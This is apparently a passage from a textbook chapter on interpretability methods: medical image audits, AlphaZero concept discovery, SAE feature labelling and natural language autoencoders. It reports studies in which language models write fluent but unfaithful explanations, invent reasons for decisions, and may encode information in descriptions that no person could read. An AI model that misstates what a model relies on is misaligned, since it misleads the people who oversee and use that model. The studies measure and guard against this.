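For tables of data, the translation is mostly a matter of undoing what developers did to the variables. They rescale numbers, fill in missing values and split one category into several yes-or-no columns, because many models need data in that form. Explanations then come out in the same form. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from projects in five fields that even a simple regression is hard to understand if its variables are. They recommend keeping a second version of the data for display, and they list properties that its variables may need:

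| Property | What it requires | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words and codes that users know | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing most natural to users | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to think the variable relates to the outcome | Missing dates of birth, as a sign of low risk |
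| Abstract concept | A combination of variables that experts have defined | Hours of video and homework attempts shown separately, instead of "participation" |
| Trackable | A link to the raw data | An estimated value that looks like a measurement |
| Simulatable | Enough detail for users to recompute the value | "Test grade over time", which could be a slope or a difference |

The properties that matter depend on the job. Security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the variables computed from them, because they had to investigate particular web domains anyway. Doctors predicting complications after heart surgery wanted to see the heart-rate trace next to its average. The research literature offered little guidance on such choices. Zytek and colleagues found that only 30 of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features defined them.

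Much of the list comes from a project in child welfare. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners in a Colorado county, the social workers and supervisors who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear regression with 461 variables estimated the likelihood that a child would have to leave home within two years and converted it into a score from 1 to 20. The team built a tool that used SHAP to show how much each variable contributed to the score. Most of the screeners' confusion came from the variables, not from the type of model or explanation.

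The child's age shows the problem. The model had a numeric variable for age and a separate yes-or-no variable for each age group. With invented contributions, a screener considering an infant's case might have seen three lines:

- Age of child: 0 (+0.1)
- Child is less than 1 year old: True (+0.9)
- Child is between the ages of 1 and 3: False (+0.2)

Translation merges the lines into one, "Age: infant", with a contribution of +1.2. The total is unchanged because contributions add up. The team also replaced "child has siblings: False" with "child does not have siblings". Instead of calling contributions "positive" and "negative", the tool used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a positive contribution raises the risk score, which social workers see as bad.

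Thirteen screeners then used the tool in a total of 73 case analyses and rated the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of them. The screeners judged helpfulness themselves and the cases used synthetic data, so the study can't show whether their decisions improved.

One variable confused people, and rewording could not fix this. Two missing parental dates of birth lowered the predicted risk considerably, and a screener objected that this could hardly be protective. The statement is readable and naturally worded, but it is not meaningful in Zytek and colleagues' sense. Such a line is a nuisance for a screener with a few minutes per case, but it may be the most useful one on the screen for an analyst who wants to repair the model, because the expert has understood what the model relies on and rejected it. A display limited to variables that make sense to experts would hide the shortcuts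 they could have caught.

However, when the screeners disagreed with a score, they tended to ignore it, and they did not use the explanations to correct the model. An analyst who wants their judgment of the model therefore has to ask for it outside the daily casework.

### Counterfactual images in a dermatology audit

Images need a different kind of translation, since a heat map can show that a mole matters without showing whether its colour, border or size does. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, had dermatologists describe counterfactual images, which are copies altered just enough to change a model's prediction. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes:

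- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

The team tested each classifier on ordinary clinical photographs and on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. For every combination of classifier and image type they trained a separate generator $G$, ten in all. It takes an image $x$ and a target level $c$ from 0 to 9, and produces an altered copy to which the classifier $f$ should give a matching probability of malignancy:

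$$f(G(x, c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05.$$

A target of 9, for example, means the generator should produce a copy that the classifier rates as 95% likely to be malignant. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures. The generator must also approximately restore the original image when given its altered copy and the original level, which discourages drastic changes.

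An earlier version of this technique could produce unfaithful explanations. Its discriminator compared each copy only with real images that had received a similar prediction, so the generator also learned to add whatever those images had in common. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on images without dots, then adding a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The old method changed the dot, although the classifier could not have learned it. Their revised method, whose discriminator compares copies with real images of all kinds, did not change the dot.

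For each original image, the dermatologists saw a "benign" and a "malignant" copy side by side. This kept them from mistaking a general side effect of the generator for something the classifier relies on. The team kept only pairs whose copies fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold and had no obvious visual defects. That left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical pairs per classifier.

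Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, independently examined the pairs in random order without knowing which copy was which. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they typed descriptions in their own words. The team grouped these into a standard list, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add new terms. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

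The attributes they named ranged from standard signs of melanoma to effects of the camera:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
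| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC | Sound; a specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Debatable; may indicate age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Debatable; may indicate the part of the body |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Debatable; may indicate body part, age or sun exposure |
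| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Almost certainly undesirable; reflects lighting or colour balance |

The dermatologists noted darker lesion pigmentation in most pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's response to darker pigmentation was reversed only on dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data.

To measure how far the dermatologists agreed with each classifier about which copy looked malignant, the team used Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

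$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With two equally likely answers, agreement on 75% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa was generally positive, but negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both image types, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreeing with experts does not guarantee accuracy.

These figures compare a person with a classifier, not the two dermatologists with each other. An attribute's score is the share of pairs in which a dermatologist noted it, averaged over the two dermatologists. If one noted hair in every pair and the other never did, hair would get the same score as if both had noted it in half of the pairs.

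### An expert panel for eye photographs and chest X-rays

The two copies in a pair from the dermatology audit can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much each difference matters. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) used a generator called StylEx that varies one attribute at a time. Clinicians described what changed in the image, and a wider panel discussed why it might predict the label.

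The analyst starts with a trained classifier and trains StylEx on the same images. Training penalizes StylEx when a reconstructed image gets a different prediction from the original, so that the generator preserves the details the classifier relies on. StylEx represents each image by many adjustable coordinates. The software raises and lowers each one and records how the classifier's prediction changes. It ranks coordinates by the share of images for which the prediction changes by more than 0.15 and discards any that push predictions in opposite directions on different images. Finally, the panel sees example images with one attribute increased or decreased.

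The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and specialists in how people use technology. An ophthalmologist interpreted the eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist the chest X-rays. They reached their conclusions by discussion, so there are no separate ratings from which to calculate agreement. The table gives one attribute for each of the eight tasks, with the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC):

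| Task and AUC | Attribute that raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract, 0.87 | Spokes running towards the centre of the lens | Known sign |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar, 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Low haemoglobin, 0.79 | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounder |
| Smoking, 0.71 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
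| High blood pressure, 0.78 | Narrower retinal arterioles | Known association |
| Male sex, 0.94 | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Opposite to earlier research; perhaps specific to this dataset |
| Abnormal chest X-ray, 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Race recorded as Black, 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Possibly bone density, with an unknown cause |

StylEx recovered the known signs without anyone specifying them, so they serve as a check on the method. Eyeliner is the clearest example of a shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female.

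The finding about bones had both a physiological and a social interpretation. Denser bones stand out more on an X-ray, and studies have reported higher average bone density in Black populations. The panel declined to record this as a biological difference between races, because race is a social category and nutrition, environmental exposure or other conditions that the dataset doesn't record could also produce a difference in bone density. The name "bone density" fits either interpretation, but the two have different consequences for how a hospital should use the model.

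The way a clinic selects patients can also create associations that look biological. A thicker corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the iris that is more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the association comes from the referral rule and may disappear at a clinic without one.

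Lang and colleagues present all these interpretations as hypotheses. They had intended to study only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or higher, but the classifiers for blood sugar and smoking were well below that, which makes unexpected attributes for those tasks harder to interpret. Google Research's summary of the work, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, presents the pale eyelid margin as a possible new signal of diabetes. In its notes, the panel also mentions make-up, hygiene practices and irritants.

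### Testing a named attribute

Once experts have named an attribute, the most direct experiment is to change only that attribute and record what happens to the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues did this for pinkness by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts. As the counterfactual images had suggested, a pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest change in any classifier's average output was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm. Software can change colour precisely, but DeGrave and colleagues knew of no reliable way to add an atypical pigment network to a lesion without altering anything else, so they did not run this test on most of the attributes they named.

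Another approach leaves the images alone and reweights the test data until the attribute no longer predicts the label. Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, call this removal via balancing. Each example with attribute $a$ and label $y$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(Y = y \mid A = a)},$$

so examples that go against the usual pattern count for more. Suppose the veterinary clinic has 50 arthritic dogs, 40 of them with a sandbag in the X-ray, and 50 healthy dogs, 10 of them with a sandbag. Among the dogs with sandbags, 80% have arthritis. Each arthritic one therefore gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and each healthy one a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$. The weighted totals are then $40 \times 1.25 = 50$ and $10 \times 5 = 50$. The same calculation balances the dogs without sandbags, and the sandbag no longer says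 anything about arthritis.

The analyst then measures how much of the model's advantage over chance disappears:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC} - 0.5}.$$

If a model relied only on the sandbag, its AUC would fall from 0.8 on the original dogs to 0.5 on the balanced ones, so the sandbag would explain all of its performance. If a model relied only on the narrowed joint, and the joint was equally informative with and without a sandbag, its AUC would not change.

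Gadgil and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that predict a patient's sex from dermoscopic images, a task that is hard even for physicians. On images from hospitals not included in training, the classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.78. The team looked for candidate cues by comparing groups of similar-looking images and then examining 1,000 pairs of counterfactual images. A dermatologist confirmed the cues found in the pairs. The team tested seven cues: age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel. To measure these across the test set, they labelled 1,000 images by hand for the visible cues, then trained a separate classifier for each cue to label the rest.

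Hair alone explained about 37% of the performance. All seven cues together explained about 44%, equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to roughly 0.66. Some of the rest may come from errors in labelling the cues, and some from properties that nobody named.

The result depends on the test data as well as the model. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained one, so the classifiers could have learned to rely on stickers without affecting the score. Balancing also removes the influence of anything that occurs together with the named attribute. If every sandbag in the clinic came with a particular X-ray machine, the calculation could not separate the effect of the bag from that of the machine. Changing the image directly avoids that problem, but it shows only that the model responds to an attribute, not how much of its accuracy depends on it.

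### Names that do not fit the feature

Even a correct observation can lead to a name that is too narrow. The dermatologists recorded "pinker background skin", but the tint often covered the whole image, and shifting the colour of the whole image reproduced the effect. An analyst who took the name literally might crop away the surrounding skin and leave the same tint in the lesion.

The label "darker background skin" is too broad because it covers several kinds of darkening. This difference was the second most common in the clinical photographs and always pushed predictions towards malignant. Sometimes the darkening formed a rim that made the lesion look larger, sometimes it fell in shadowed areas and sometimes it covered all of the skin. The cause could be lighting, camera settings or the patient's skin tone, which DeGrave and colleagues could not separate with their generator. Varying the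 brightness of training images might help with lighting, but a dependence on skin tone would call for more photographs of patients with dark skin. The SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin, responded most strongly to the darkening.

Experts are also good at explaining an association after they have seen it. Lang and colleagues found that a higher collarbone position lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. A high collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at the bedside, and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the expert panel would have expected the opposite. Only after seeing the result, the panel pointed out that this dataset happened to contain relatively more White patients among the bedside X-rays, which fits the result. An alternative explanation, based on curvature of the spine, also predicted the opposite of what the classifier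 did.

The effect of exposure on chest X-rays is even less settled. Lang and colleagues found an attribute that raised predictions of abnormality, but they call it underexposure in their abstract and over-exposure in their results. They suggest the effect arises because bedside X-rays, often of sicker patients, vary more in exposure. That would fit either direction, so it can't show which description is right.

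An explanation of the hair finding has a similar problem. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), a news article about the dermatology audit, co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain why hair sometimes raised the predicted risk on clinical photographs, but on dermoscopic images hair usually lowered it. This proposed cause needs its own test, such as counting how often hair appears in each class of the training data.

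Disagreement between experts is harder to detect, because both projects combined opinions before reporting them, one by averaging and the other by discussion. The standard list in the dermatology audit saved time, but it may have steered the dermatologists towards differences they had already named. Keeping each expert's original descriptions would at least show whether they saw the same thing. Biases in expert judgement and labels written by language models raise further problems.

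### Concepts without a name

Sometimes experts have no word for what a model has learned. Chess offers a good test, because programs play better than any human and experts can demonstrate understanding by choosing moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network nevertheless represents many concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players do not already have.

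They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and the team compared the line it preferred with inferior ones. If $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity at the same point of an inferior line, then the direction should satisfy

$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \geq v^{\top} z_t^{-}$$

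at every step. Among the directions that fit, the method favours sparse ones, which involve few of the network's units. Positions in which the same direction separates good lines from bad ones then serve as examples of the concept.

Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first checked whether a concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, by training it on some of the example positions and testing whether it found the stronger version's moves in others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The team then kept a concept only if the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's direction more accurately than its activity on positions from grandmaster games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

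Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
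|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

The concepts remained hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen. Provoking a weakness and making a sacrifice are both familiar ideas, but Schut and colleagues could describe what this puzzle shared with the others only loosely, as using tactical threats for long-term aims. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2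 of 4.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with four players and a few puzzles per concept, is a proof of concept. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange-looking moves. The team controlled for this in the experiments with the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those positions helped much less than examples of the concept. The grandmaster experiment had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, which would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

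Teaching by example is also risky in medicine in a way that it isn't in chess, because the expert might learn a shortcut. AlphaZero's results are good evidence that its unusual moves are sound, but a medical classifier's accuracy can come from a shortcut such as the sandbag. A radiologist who learned an unnamed pattern from the classifier's examples might learn that shortcut too.

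## Explanations written by language models

Naming by hand is slow, as the dermatology audit showed, and a sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features. Analysts therefore increasingly use language models, which can write an explanation for every prediction or feature.

An explanation written by a language model can be fluent (it reads well) and plausible (it fits what the reader already knows about the subject) without being faithful. In the earlier example of the 11-year-old dog, age and weight raised the score for hip arthritis, while long walks lowered it. A language model might write that the dog is at risk because of its age, its weight and the strain of long daily walks. This sentence is fluent, and many owners would find it plausible, but it is wrong about the effect of the walks, and a veterinarian who sees only the sentence cannot detect the error.

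### Narratives from attribution scores

Language models are most often used to turn a list of attributions into prose. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4o the most influential variables behind a prediction, each with its name, value and SHAP contribution, plus a line about what the model predicts. If a house has 2,090 square feet of living space, with a contribution of 16,382, GPT-4o typically writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. The user can add a few hand-written narratives for the language model to imitate.

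A second GPT-4o prompt, the Grader, compares each narrative with the list. It grades accuracy (whether the values and directions are correct), completeness (whether anything is missing) and fluency (here meaning similarity to the hand-written samples). The system grades conciseness by word count. An application can then show an ordinary chart in place of any narrative with a low grade. Writing and grading a narrative cost about 0.4 cents.

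On 50 narratives, some with deliberate errors, the Grader's accuracy ratings matched human labels 96% of the time, and it rated only one of the 16 inaccurate narratives as accurate. But the team had adjusted the prompt using these same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so this was not an independent test.

Without samples, the narratives got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only 2.5 out of 4 for fluency. Adding five hand-written samples raised fluency to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.1. The Grader deducted some of these marks by mistake. It failed a correct narrative about a mushroom, and in the two best-scoring set-ups it gave every narrative in one collection about PDF files zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect this was because the samples used phrases such as "the larger file size", while the Grader had no information about typical sizes.

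More recent studies rely less on a language model's verdict. They build on automated measures proposed in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). A language model reads the narrative without seeing the attributions and fills in a form stating which variables appear, their order of importance, their values, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Ordinary code then compares the form with the attributions. This measures only whether the narrative is faithful to the attributions, so if SHAP misrepresents the model, a perfectly faithful narrative will repeat the mistake.

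In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) applied this check to 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, each about four variables. On average, 99% of the values, 96% of the directions and 90% of the ranks were correct. But each narrative can contain a dozen such details, so about 30 of the 100 had at least one error. He and Martens had chosen this batch, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement.

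He and Martens then reported the errors to a language model and had it rewrite the narratives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 unfaithful narratives remained after one revision and 3 after two. Telling the model only which variable had which kind of error worked better than giving it detailed instructions for fixing the error, which left 8 or 9 unfaithful narratives. When they added an editor, another language model that looked for awkward transitions and gaps in logic, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. Editing for fluency can make a narrative less faithful, because moving a sentence can change which variable appears to matter most.

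Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, compared five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. Each narrative had to explain the three variables with the largest SHAP values:

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
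| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In a manual check of 100 narratives, the extracted details were fully correct for 94. The more expensive models were clearly more faithful, so these error rates will probably soon be out of date.

The kind of error may last longer. In 86% of the cases where the language model got the direction of a variable's effect wrong, it presented a variable that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, the opposite of what most people would expect. GPT-4o mini never correctly described this value or two others like it. Even the two best models got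 them wrong in 6% to 20% of cases.

For a third of the students, all three listed variables pointed towards passing, although the predictive model had predicted failure. Two of the language models then invented a reason for the failure, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also mentioned health for 28% of the students in poor health. In nearly half of these cases, it wrote that health affected the outcome, despite being told in the prompt that the predictive model had not used it.

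Such errors matter most when an analyst is looking for shortcuts that the model has learned. An attribution that contradicts common sense, like the missing dates of birth that lowered the predicted risk to a child, may be the first sign that something is wrong with the model, but a language model tends to replace such an attribution with something more sensible.

Readers are unlikely to notice errors in a language model's explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a paragraph in which a language model attributed a borrower's high risk to age, income, home ownership and the purpose of the loan. Three of these four factors had lowered the risk score, but the paragraph was fluent, suitably hedged and correct about the overall level of risk. This single example gives no error rate, but it shows why a reader's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.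 In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of a general audience found narratives based on SHAP values convincing, which is a measure of plausibility. In the same study's credit-scoring task, people answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly with narratives than with SHAP values alone.

### Explanations of what a model misses

A language model can propose its own explanation instead of rewording an attribution. *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) does this with a method called MARICL, which selects the cases that an existing model predicts worst. For each case, the language model receives the residual $r = y - \hat{y}$, the difference between the true value and the prediction. It writes a few sentences about what the existing model fails to capture and a formula that corrects the prediction, then revises both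 based on where the formula still fails.

In one dataset, from experiments that produce proteins in a test tube, a linear model underestimated the yield when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both plentiful. The language model proposed that the two reinforce each other and added a term proportional to their product, plus a term for folinic acid that levels off at high concentrations. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, rose from 0.41 to 0.65.

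Anyone can test the formula by running it on new data. On artificial data with a known rule, all eight formulas the method kept contained both of the rule's nonlinear terms, and none used the irrelevant variable. The accompanying sentences are harder to test. Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of the ingredients, so the column labelled "NAD" held the values for something else. The method still improved on the linear model, with an $R^2$ of 0.49, but in three of five runs the text described biochemistry that did not fit the real ingredients. One run produced the familiar account of NAD and spermidine, although the columns with those names contained folinic acid and a buffer called HEPES. The language model had taken part of its explanation from the names, which could not be detected from the improved predictions.

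Three language models and two people rated corrections from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The people gave MARICL's corrections an average of 4.1 for readability and 3.6 for plausibility, close to the language models' 4.3 and 3.9. Neither person was a domain expert. The 230 corrections they rated concerned incomes, popularity at school and the classification of zoo animals, where general knowledge helps a lot. In a separate test on 100 corrections with shuffled ingredient names, the people flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, while the language models flagged between 55 and 69.

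This audit shows that non-specialists find the explanations readable and believable, and that they can notice many explanations based on the wrong names. Some of the 80 flags may be false alarms, since shuffling the names doesn't always make an explanation wrong. An explanation that nobody flagged may still be incorrect. Rezaei and Krishnan say that confirming an explanation requires expert review, and they describe the corrections as hypotheses.

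They also found a simple safeguard. When the prompt allowed the language model to decline if it found no interpretable structure, it declined in four of five runs on data with shuffled outcomes and in none of the runs on the real data.

### Labels for internal features

Attributions for tabular data refer to named variables, but sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have no names, so a language model has to infer a label for each feature from the texts on which it is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this process on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. The study collected 20 text snippets for each feature, five from each quarter of its range of activation strength, because the strongest examples alone can give too narrow a picture. Three language models each independently wrote a label for every feature.

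Three scores, on which 0.5 is chance level, measure how well a label fits:

- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and decides which snippets in a mixed set activate the feature.
- **Fuzz.** It reads snippets with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.
- **Embedding.** A program converts the label and the snippets into lists of numbers and tests whether the label is more similar to the active snippets than to the inactive ones.

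All three test only one aspect of faithfulness, which is whether the label predicts when the feature is active. They don't test whether the feature affects the model's output. Because the inactive snippets are random, a label can also be too broad and still score well. For example, a feature that is active only on mentions of sandbags could get a high detection score with the label "veterinary equipment", since few random snippets mention sandbags or other veterinary equipment.

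Agreement between the three labels provides another check. Kim and colleagues split the labels into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings. The consensus score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, W_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of language models with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Each language model has a weight of 1 to divide among its phrases. If two language models write "missing items" and the third writes "legal records", the first group contributes $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$ and the second contributes 0, so $S$ is one third. Full agreement gives 1. However, language models can agree because they share a bias.

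A low score doesn't reveal whether the label is poor or the feature has no meaning to describe. The tool that Kim and colleagues built helps a researcher distinguish four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What is wrong | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | The SAE |
| Noisy activation | The active snippets have no coherent pattern | The SAE |
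| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | The labels |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | The labels |

Incoherent splitting is easy to overlook because each label can be correct on its own. One feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for the second feature, "references to 'state'", was faithful. A researcher noticed the arbitrary division only after reading the snippets for both features side by side.

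Three people tested the tool. Kim and colleagues call them domain experts, but their field was interpretability, so they were checking language-model features rather than, say, medical concepts. Each judged between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. Overall, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. If that is roughly right, better labels would fix only a small share of the failures.

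The percentages are uncertain because the classifier was often wrong. To measure its accuracy, one of the study's authors labelled 233 features with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues then compared the classifier's judgements and the researchers' own with these labels, using macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and is 1 for a perfect match. The researchers scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29. Many of the 233 features were ambiguous, and the reference labels are themselves a matter of judgement.

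Even so, fully automatic checking missed most noisy features. Fixed thresholds on the automatic scores flagged only 10% of them as noisy and classified 58% as well explained. In the sessions with a researcher, 67% to 87% of noisy features were recognised.

The researchers paid little attention to the automatic scores, but the proposed labels did influence them. One researcher read the labels before the snippets. For a feature labelled "missing", this researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The label was correct, because the snippets expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted", and the researcher later reversed the verdict. The same thing happened with two other features. The two researchers who first formed their own hypothesis from the snippets did not have this problem. A physician or biologist who checks labels should probably form a hypothesis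 first too.

All three found it hardest to decide why an explanation had failed, and one said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Another asked for a random sample of the classifier's decisions to check. The most useful request for experts in any field was to be able to type in new text and see whether it activates the feature, since a fixed set of snippets can fit several interpretations.

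### Descriptions of a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder translates a language model's internal activity at one point in a text into a few short paragraphs, without needing a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

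The method uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation $h$, the list of numbers at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to that point, receives the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$:

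$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gives it a warm start, using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model would probably attend to at the end of each of a set of text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow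 a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor continues to learn from them. This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss favors any text from which the reconstructor can recover the right numbers, even if the text is false or no person could understand it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE increased. The warm start and an extra penalty in training keep the descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

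A readable description can still contain invented details. Suppose a language model reads a clinic's note about a Labrador with a stiff hip, and the verbalizer mentions a German shepherd. Much of the activation could concern dogs, hips and clinical notes in general, so the reconstruction may still be close and the wrong breed may add little to the loss.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for ordinary texts and used Claude Haiku 4.5, which itself makes some mistakes, to compare each checkable claim with the text. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about specific details. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The false claims were usually still related to the subject.

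The team also generated descriptions at each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that recurred across several of them were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to verify individual claims this way. False claims were common. Their rate stayed roughly constant during training even as the FVE, which measures how much of the activation survives translation into text and back, increased, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that the descriptions are more truthful.

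Comparing a description with the text can only check claims about what the model has read. Analysts are more interested in what the model has inferred or is about to do, and nobody knows how often descriptions of those things are wrong. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could add a plausible inference that the original model never made.

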